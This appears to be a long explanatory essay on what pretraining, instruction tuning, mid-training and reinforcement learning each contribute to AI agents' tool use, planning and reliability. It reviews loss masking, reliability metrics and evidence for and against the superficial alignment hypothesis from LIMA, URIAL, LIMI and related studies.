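# What pretraining and instruction tuning each contribute to an AI agent's tool use, planning and reliability

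## The training stages and what an agent needs

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running a program, editing a file or sending a message. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large, mostly unlabelled body of text and code. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further training on examples that pair a request with a desired response. For agents, these examples are often trajectories, which are full records of attempts at a task, including the request, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Instruction tuning on trajectories is called trajectory tuning.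 Post-training covers every step after the base model, including instruction tuning, training on preferences between answers and reinforcement learning.

The stages differ enormously in size. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives around 0.6 billion tokens of SFT against 4 trillion of pretraining, or one token of tuning for every six or seven thousand of pretraining. Yet a base model given a question may simply continue with another question, while the tuned model answers it. Hence the dispute over whether the small stage adds abilities or mostly brings out what the large one put there. (The small stage is also less small than it was: *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes its growth from a relatively short phase into a massive one.)

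The two-stage recipe dates from 2018, when OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model on books and then fine-tuned it separately for each labelled task. In 2021, Google's FLAN tuned a single model on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions, and the model improved on kinds of task that weren't in the tuning data. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, was trained on demonstrations of how to answer the requests users actually make, and then by reinforcement learning on human preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the number of InstructGPT demonstrations at roughly 13,000 and notes that modern systems often train on millions. One current example is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model family, for which the developers publish the data and checkpoints of every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.15 million prompts in the instruction-tuning set,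 of which some 228,000 concern tool use.

### The two objectives

Pretraining minimises one quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of a document, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum over trillions of tokens.

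The formula contains no term for truth or success. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A base model trained on such books may complete a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good completion under its objective.

Instruction tuning keeps the same arithmetic and changes the text. As Chan and colleagues set out, each example is now an instruction with its target response, and a chat template joins the two into one sequence, with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The loss also leaves out part of the sequence:

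$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In loss masking, the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the assistant produced and 0 for all others, so the sum includes only the assistant's tokens. The model still reads the masked tokens, because they remain in $x_{<t}$, but it is not trained to produce them. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) applies the same formula to conversations with tools, setting the mask to 1 for reasoning and tool calls and to 0 for user messages and tool outputs.

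Masking the user's words mostly makes training more efficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Masking the tool results matters more, for reasons that are easier to see by following an agent through a task.

### The agent loop, and where the loss falls

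A model only emits tokens, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of them into actions. The harness first adds a schema for each available tool to the model's context, giving the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model generates text until it emits a call in the agreed format. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the context and lets the model continue, repeating this until the model replies without a call. Lambert writes the whole loop in about a dozen lines of code in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. In Xu's survey, *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the loop also retrieves stored memory before each step and checks each proposed action before running it. Raschka stresses that the application, not the model, executes the tool, so instruction tuning cannot give a model access to a private calendar.

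Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free half-hour on Thursday and invite a colleague, Priya. The assistant has two tools, one that reads the user's calendar and one that sends invitations. The table lists the resulting trajectory in order. The middle column shows what would happen if the same record appeared as plain text in a pretraining corpus.

| Part of the trajectory | Loss in pretraining | Loss in trajectory tuning |
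|---|---|---|
| Schemas of the two tools | yes | no |
| The user's request | yes | no |
| Reasoning: Thursday's meetings have to be known first | yes | yes |
| Call to the calendar tool, with Thursday's date | yes | yes |
| Calendar result: meetings from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 11:30 to 17:00 | yes | no |
| Reasoning: 11:00 to 11:30 is free | yes | yes |
| Call to the invitation tool, with Priya's address and 11:00 | yes | yes |
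| Result: a confirmation that the invitation went out | yes | no |
| Final answer to the user | yes | yes |

No model can know this user's meetings in advance, so computing loss on the calendar result row could only teach it what calendars tend to look like, and a model practised in writing plausible calendars is more likely to make one up. Lambert's rule is that the model must not learn to predict the external system. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, gives the same reason. Without a mask, training would reward memorising rows of particular databases and would update the model on tokens it never chose. The mask is easy to get wrong in practice. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" SFT.

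Masking also has a drawback. *ACC* (2026) writes out the loss turn by turn and points out that a token inside a tool result affects the weights only indirectly, through the later tokens that carry loss. The paper calls this a supervision blind spot and concludes that the model never learns to combine evidence scattered over many turns. That seems too strong in general. In the calendar example, the reasoning that 11:00 to 11:30 is free carries loss, and a model can predict those times reliably only by reading the calendar result, so the training rewards careful reading at that step. The paper's conclusion is more convincing for long trajectories, where most of the loss falls on choosing the next call and very little of it depends on something the agent read twenty turns earlier.

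The table also shows that the tools do not run during trajectory tuning, since all their results are recordings. Every assistant token has equal weight in the sum, so the meeting time, on which the whole task depends, counts no more than a comma in the final answer.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

Between general pretraining and instruction tuning, many developers now add mid-training, which is further next-token training on a smaller, selected mixture of data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as keeping the pretraining objective but shifting the data towards mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions, with enough general text to preserve what the model has already learned. Some papers call this continual pretraining, while Tu and colleagues use "continued pre-training" for training on a new domain without the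 same care to preserve the original mix. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, after a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion. Because mid-training keeps the pretraining objective, the loss covers every token of a trajectory in the mixture, including the calendar entries, unless the developers add a mask.

Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the recorded demonstration. The model attempts the task itself, the harness really runs its calls, and a program or another model scores the outcome. The training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. Formally it maximises the expected reward

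$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the model produced, $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a policy for choosing actions, and $R(\tau)$ is the score. In the calendar task a checker might look for an invitation to Priya in a slot that is free, and would not care whether the agent's wording matched anyone's. Tool results usually stay masked here as well. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, see the main use of RL in choices that imitation handles badly, such as when to call a tool at all and which call in a long chain deserves the credit for success. But RL needs something to work on. If no attempt ever succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, therefore asks SFT to deliver output formats that a checker can parse, broad coverage of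 tasks, and enough skill over many turns that the rewards refine behaviour and need not teach it from scratch.

In most pipelines, preference training comes between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In Verma's summary of post-training, SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RL with checkable rewards teaches judgement using a program that checks the answers.

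### Tool use, planning and reliability

Tool use means deciding whether to call a tool, choosing which one, filling in its arguments and reading the result. An agent can fail at each of these steps separately. When scheduling a meeting for Thursday, it might guess when the user is free without checking the calendar, call the wrong tool, pass the date in a format the tool rejects, or retrieve the right calendar but book a time that is already taken. Benchmarks differ in which of these failures they detect. Some compare the agent's call with a reference call, while others check only whether the task was completed, so a model can do well on one kind and poorly on the other.

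Planning means ordering steps towards a goal. The calendar task needs very little planning, because the agent only has to read the calendar and then send the invitation. Planning matters more when steps depend on one another, when an early choice rules out later ones, or when a result forces the agent to change course.

Reliability covers accuracy, consistency, and knowing when to stop or ask. For accuracy and consistency there are standard measures. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1, and the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

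$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A stricter metric, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p^k$ under the same assumption. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced it because an agent gets only one attempt with each customer.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@5 and pass^5. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 50%, but one always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With five attempts, the steady agent has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%. The erratic agent has a pass@5 of about 97% and a pass^5 of about 3%. The erratic agent can do more at its best, but a company would prefer the steady one to run its refund system.

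*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as separate from accuracy. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, it divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Its score for consistency of outcomes is the average over tasks of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The steady agent above scores 1 and the erratic one 0. Separating reliability from accuracy is useful for measurement because it shows differences that an average success rate hides. It is awkward as a definition, though, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency. That is a good reason to count accuracy as part of reliability and to report consistency alongside accuracy.

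Their measurements show why consistency needs its own column. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in τ-bench and in GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Outcome consistency stayed low even with the sampling temperature set to zero where models allowed it, a setting that should remove deliberate randomness from their choices.

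Knowing when to stop or ask is the hardest part to score. If Priya's surname matches two people in the address book, the agent should ask the user which one to invite, but a benchmark that gives credit only for sent invitations will count that question as a failure. Knowing when to stop or ask depends partly on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

All these measures also depend on the harness. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment in which one model, before any RL in the study, solved 3.8% of the tasks in a software-repair benchmark with one harness and 34.6% with another. A comparison between two training stages therefore means little unless both are tested with the same harness.

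### Two limits on the evidence

The obvious way to find out what instruction tuning contributes is to test a base model against its released "instruct" version. Unfortunately the released version has usually had preference training or RL as well, so the difference between the two does not isolate SFT. Olmo 3 shows how far this can mislead, because Ettinger and colleagues report separate scores for each stage of their 32-billion-parameter instruct model:

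| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| LitQA2 (questions answered with literature-search tools) | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| BFCL (choosing functions and arguments) | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |

Anyone who saw only the final mathematics score would credit instruction tuning with a gain that came largely from later training. For function calling, the same mistake would overstate its contribution by less than two points. SFT's share of the gain varies so much between agent tasks that no fixed correction to the final score will recover it. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Lambert reports a rise from 55.7 after SFT to 82.7 after RL on τ-bench's telecom tasks, and from 63.5 to 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs.

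In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned a model on 30,395 verified trajectories, which raised its score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, from 52.4 to 85.1. Preference training then raised it to 88.2. Because they report the stages separately, this is good evidence for what trajectory tuning can do. Their results label the starting model "Base", but it is Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The 33-point gain therefore measures what trajectory tuning adds to an instruct model, and a true base model might gain more or less.

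A low score for a base model may reflect an unfamiliar prompt format more than a missing ability. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the output was gibberish because the base model could not use the template's special tokens. The paper therefore used plain prompts for the base model and the chat format for the tuned one, so its comparison varied the format as well as the model. Format affects tuned models too. Šekrst found that tuned models prompted without the chat template went most of the way back towards base-model behaviour in how they described themselves.

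The word "unlabelled" is also only partly accurate, because recent pretraining text contains instructions, worked solutions and logs of conversations with chatbots, some included by accident and some by design. In Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, about 6% of the tokens are instruction data and about 8% are written-out reasoning. In a test on an earlier version of the mixture, such data raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7 before any instruction tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) adds reasoning data even earlier, training models from scratch on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning data. A "base model" from either project has therefore already been trained on much of what instruction tuning would otherwise introduce.

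How much this matters is uncertain. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had assistant transcripts in its pretraining data, yet Šekrst found that talking in the first person as an AI became the default only with SFT. That result concerns a manner of speaking in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to tool calls. Some older models are cleaner cases. Pythia, a family built for research, was trained on a corpus that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because newer ones, such as Llama, may have been trained on other models' output. However, these older models are weak agents by present standards, so comparisons based on them teach us less about agents.

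## The case that pretraining supplies the abilities

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it talks to people. This position in the dispute is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the name they gave it. Alignment here covers both instruction tuning and preference training. A subdistribution of formats is one of the many ways of writing in the pretraining corpus, such as that of a patient expert, an exam paper or a forum quarrel.

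If this is right, a few good examples should be enough, because picking out a style takes far less information than teaching a subject. To test this, Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference training or RL. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

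Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of four commercial models as of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of its own base model tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers improved the output, but more examples of the same kind did not.

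This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A thousand examples might still teach something new, and people who compare two chat answers respond to tone and layout as well as substance. A more direct test would be to get the behaviour from a base model without demonstrating it in training.

### Instruction following without instruction tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The models' choices differed mostly on stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and mostly near the start of the answer.

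URIAL replaces tuning with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes the assistant's role and gives three sample exchanges in a friendly, well-organised style. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5. With URIAL, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.44 and 4.67 for their official tuned versions. On the weaker Llama-2-7B, the prompt raised the average from 2.90 to 4.33, a little short of the tuned model's 4.47.

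The token percentages overstate the base model's ability, though, because at every position it reads a prefix that the tuned model wrote, which already points it in the right direction. A small share of differing tokens may also matter a great deal. As Hewitt, Liu and colleagues note in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change could still be very complicated. Similarly, the date in an agent's call to a calendar tool is only a few tokens long, but the call is useless if the date is wrong.

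URIAL is also weaker in longer exchanges. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares base models prompted with URIAL to their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test. The base models were competitive on the first turn but significantly worse on the second, perhaps because the prompt contains only single-turn examples. That is a bad sign for agents, which may need dozens of turns. Lin and colleagues themselves say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

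Hewitt and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's answers alone, with an empty string in place of each question. This training never showed the models which answer went with which request. A language model then compared their responses on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, with those of models tuned on the full question-answer pairs. The answer-only models still won about 43% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models without this tuning won 2.4% and 4.7%.

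Their explanation is that a base model already connects requests with replies, but gives every good reply too low a probability to produce it unprompted. This can be checked without any tuning. Take two instructions $x$ and $x'$ with their proper responses $y$ and $y'$, and see whether

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different instruction, even if both probabilities are tiny. Instruction tuning did not improve results on this measure. Base Llama-2-7B passed on 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version on 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

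Tuning on quite unsuitable data also worked. A Llama-2-7B tuned only to write poems from their titles still answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose, and won 22.9% of comparisons. One tuned on school mathematics won 23.7%. The exception was a model tuned on chess records, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues also used three handwritten rules to adjust the base model's probabilities so that it ended answers sooner, changed how often it used 15 particular words, and avoided repeating tokens. This won 24.4% of comparisons without any further training.

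In any such result, the "base" model might already have trained on instructions. OLMo-7B is a useful control because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining, and it behaved much like Llama-2. So the case that pretraining supplies the link between request and reply is strong for chat. It is less obvious that the same holds for tools, because the web is full of questions followed by answers but presumably contains far fewer requests followed by a correctly formatted call to a tool whose schema was just given.

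### LIMI and the extension to agents

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for agents in *LIMI*, with 78 trajectories in place of LIMA's 1,000 answers. Sixty of the requests behind these trajectories came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 drafted the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students then worked through every request with GPT-5 as the agent, repeating each one until the agent succeeded. Xiao and colleagues used the trajectories to tune GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters.

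They tested the result on AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks in software and research, such as building a chat system or finding datasets that meet complicated conditions. The score averages three measures of how much the agent completes and how quickly. LIMI scored 73.5. Among untuned competitors, Qwen3-235B scored 27.5, Kimi-K2 24.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 11.9. The comparison with other tuning data is more informative, because the starting model and training settings stay the same:

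| Data used to tune GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| Coding-agent dataset | 10,000 | 47.8 |
| Web-agent dataset | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |

The often-quoted 53.7% improvement over training on 10,000 examples is relative, and amounts to about 26 points. It is also weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size than it seems. Two of the three alternative datasets, including one with only 260 examples, made the model worse, so they probably suited the benchmark badly at any size. LIMI's data suited it well. Xiao and colleagues illustrate a high-quality demonstration with a request to build the board game Gomoku, which is also one of AgencyBench's ten tasks. This doesn't show that the task was in the training set, but it does suggest that the training and test tasks were similar in kind.

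Part of the gain also looks like familiarity with a harness. LIMI's training trajectories were recorded in a command-line environment called SII CLI. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, GLM-4.5 scored 36.8 inside that environment and 52.6 outside it, while LIMI scored 45.6 and 49.1. Tuning recovered some of what the model lost by working in an unfamiliar harness, but slightly lowered its score without that harness. Across all the general benchmarks, the average score without the environment rose only from 48.7 to 50.0.

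A bigger problem is that GLM-4.5 is not a base model. Its developers had already post-trained it for tool use, and Xiao and colleagues cite a tool-calling success rate of 90.6%. Their experiment therefore shows how little further training it takes to redirect an existing agent, but not how that agent acquired its skills. The 78 trajectories are also long, averaging 42,400 tokens each. Together they total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times the size of LIMA's dataset, although much of that is tool output.

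A follow-up, *daVinci-Agency* (2026), has the same limitation, but the source of its data makes it more informative. It builds long tasks from chains of linked code changes in real software projects, and tunes GLM-4.6 on 239 trajectories averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. The model's score on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, rose by 47% in relative terms. GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories itself and graded them against the human developers' code, so no stronger model supplied the skill. The grading accepted only close matches and allowed up to three rounds of corrections, which did bring in outside information. Still, tuning mostly made the model reliable at things it could already do some of the time.

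### Scores that keep rising

The main objection comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They take the hypothesis to imply that a small number of examples will bring a model close to its best score on a task, and they tested this on tasks with right and wrong answers. Starting from base models of the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, they tuned each on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

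$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the fitted values are $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, which give about 35% accuracy at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. For coding, where $b$ is 23.43, it multiplies accuracy by only about 1.1. The formula can only describe the measured range, since for mathematics it would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

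To see what the extra examples improved, they also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning teaches only format.

One of their experiments weakens the earlier evidence more directly. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers side by side, using LIMA's own grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84% of the time. Such comparisons are the main evidence for LIMA and for answer-only tuning, and they can evidently reward a well-presented wrong answer. On the multi-step questions, though, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

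In a test closer to agent work, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote questions that require one step beyond the news itself. They put the relevant event in the prompt, much as a search tool would. The base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% after tuning on LIMA and 71% after tuning on older multi-step questions. The gain from 34% to 48% may well come from learning to answer in the expected way. The rest came from practice at using a fact in the context to reach another, which an agent has to do whenever it reads a tool result.

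Even so, a rising curve does not show where an ability comes from, because scores would improve with more data whether tuning builds the ability or makes the model use an existing one more often. The curves for different base models on the same task also did not cross, so the better base model stayed ahead however much tuning data both received. Further progress required a more exact definition of "already there."

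### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, February 2026) gives such a definition, based on how much one has to add to a pretrained model before it performs well. By analogy, a trained cook needs one line of instructions to make an omelette while someone who has never seen a kitchen needs several pages, and the difference in length measures what the cook already knows.

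The definition starts with a task $T$, which consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a scoring function $S(x, y)$ that grades output $y$ for input $x$. For school mathematics, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program $P$ takes an input and returns an output $P(x)$, and its score is its average grade:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

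The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

For 90% on school mathematics this would presumably be enormous, because the program would have to contain everything needed to read English and reason about quantities. Now let the program use the weights $\theta$ of a language model free of charge, and write $P_\theta$ for a program with that access:

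$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have a large $C(T_\delta)$ but a small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, at a fairly high $\delta$.

No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper limit. A program's length includes its Python script and any data supplied with it, but not standard software libraries. Some programs include a prompt, some include training examples and tune the model on them before answering, and some include a small add-on to the weights. The model itself is used to compress the text to $-\log_2 p_\theta$ bits per token, which is the pretraining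 loss in different units. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add very little length.

Even very short programs raised scores substantially. The pretrained models tested, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without modification. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much text as a short paragraph) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A similarly short program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Further gains required much longer programs. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs did not improve on this substantially.

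This is also how Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Because $\delta$ is part of the definition, a task may need very little added information for a good score and a great deal for an excellent one, so a performance curve that keeps rising doesn't contradict the hypothesis. This works as a reply to the claim that a few examples must saturate a task, but it gives up some of what made the original hypothesis interesting. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so no single measurement could refute the claim.

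They then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits, whereas on the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. For SmolLM3, post-training both shortened the program and raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

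However, both models' post-training included the GSM8K training data and data for IFEval, the instruction-following test in the same comparison, so some of the shortening comes from training for those tests. Post-training here also includes RL, so the comparison does not isolate instruction tuning.

A deeper problem is that the definition counts a program's length but not its running time. A few kilobytes of code can hold the rules of chess and a routine for learning by self-play, and with enough computing time that code will turn random weights into a strong player. It would be odd to conclude that the ability was already in the random weights. The definition avoids this mistake because it counts chess as simple with or without the model. But for mathematics or translation, nobody can estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length without the model, so nobody can rule out that some of the ability arises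 during the tuning that a short program starts.

### Attempts to isolate the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of alignment physically. In a language model, many layers of processing turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h_t$, and a final matrix $W$ turns that list into a score for every possible next token, $W h_t$. Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of a base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the final matrix, so that its output came as close as possible to that of the aligned model. The corrected model can choose its words differently, but its processing of the text before that point is unchanged. Whatever the correction recovers, they call superficial. For Llama-2-13B and its chat version, the results were:

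| Test | Base | Base with corrected final matrix | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, share correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, share true and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxigen, toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, share of harmful answers | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Avoiding toxic and harmful answers was entirely superficial in this sense, at least in chat. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the correction recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of those gains to reasoning and to integrating information from the context. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The corrected model followed the same orderly steps as the aligned model and got all three subtotals right, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894, while the aligned model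 got the correct total of 694.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "superficial" need not mean confined to the last layer. They found that training only this layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, and that other short programs did far better on the same problems. The objection is fair, so the missing 42% in mathematics cannot count as knowledge that alignment created. The base model may already have had that knowledge, out of reach of a change to the final matrix. The experiment behind the 42% figure does show that tuning changes how the model processes its context, not just which words it chooses. Agents depend on that processing to combine results from several tool calls.

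Research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, provides a harder test of the hypothesis. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, grouped the sentences in such chains into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its internal activations. They then had the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to decide which vector to apply and when. If this hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to perform the steps and lacked only the ability to choose when to use them.

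On mathematics tests, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model for four models trained with RL, but 11% for four models tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training on such demonstrations teaches models new ways of reasoning. If so, the hypothesis fails for supervised tuning, the stage LIMA studied. Whether RL ever does more than amplify existing ability is a separate dispute.

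Their positive result is more conclusive than their negative one. Success with a handful of vectors is good evidence that the steps were already there, but failure might only mean that so few vectors are too crude. Recovery among the tuned models also grew with size, from almost nothing in the two smallest to between 15% and 20% in the two largest, so larger base models may already contain more of what the demonstrations teach. The source of the demonstrations could matter too. LIMI tuned GLM-4.5 on trajectories from GPT-5, which might have taught it something new, whereas *daVinci-Agency* used self-generated trajectories, which had much less scope to do so.

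## The case that demonstrations teach new skills

A demonstration of tool use can teach a model a format, facts about particular tools, or a general policy for using tools. The format is the shape of a valid call and the habit of stopping after it to wait for a result. The facts include details such as the name of a booking function and its required arguments. The policy is the set of skills that carry over to unfamiliar tools, such as deciding whether a call is needed, reading a new schema, using one result in the next call, and changing course after an error.

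Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept that tuning teaches the format of tool calls and facts about particular tools, since nobody expects pretraining to cover a company's private booking system. The dispute is mostly about whether tuning also teaches a policy for using tools. If it does, the tuned model should do better with tools that were absent from its training, and the improvement should be too large to be explained by better-formatted calls.

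### From Toolformer to Agent-FLAN

Many early tool-using agents relied on prompts alone. Hu and colleagues say developers shifted to supervised training in 2023 and 2024 because repeated prompting was slow and expensive, and because long chains of prompted actions broke down easily.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a base model label its own training data. They gave GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of calls to each of five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar. GPT-J then inserted calls of its own into ordinary web text. Schick and colleagues ran these calls and kept the ones that made the following words easier to predict, which they defined as

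$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

Here $L_i^+$ is the loss on the words after position $i$ when the model has the call and its result, $L_i^-$ is the lower of the losses when it has the call without the result and when it has neither, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold. For example, if a sentence mentions that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test and then gives the percentage, a calculator result of 0.29 helps the model predict "29%".

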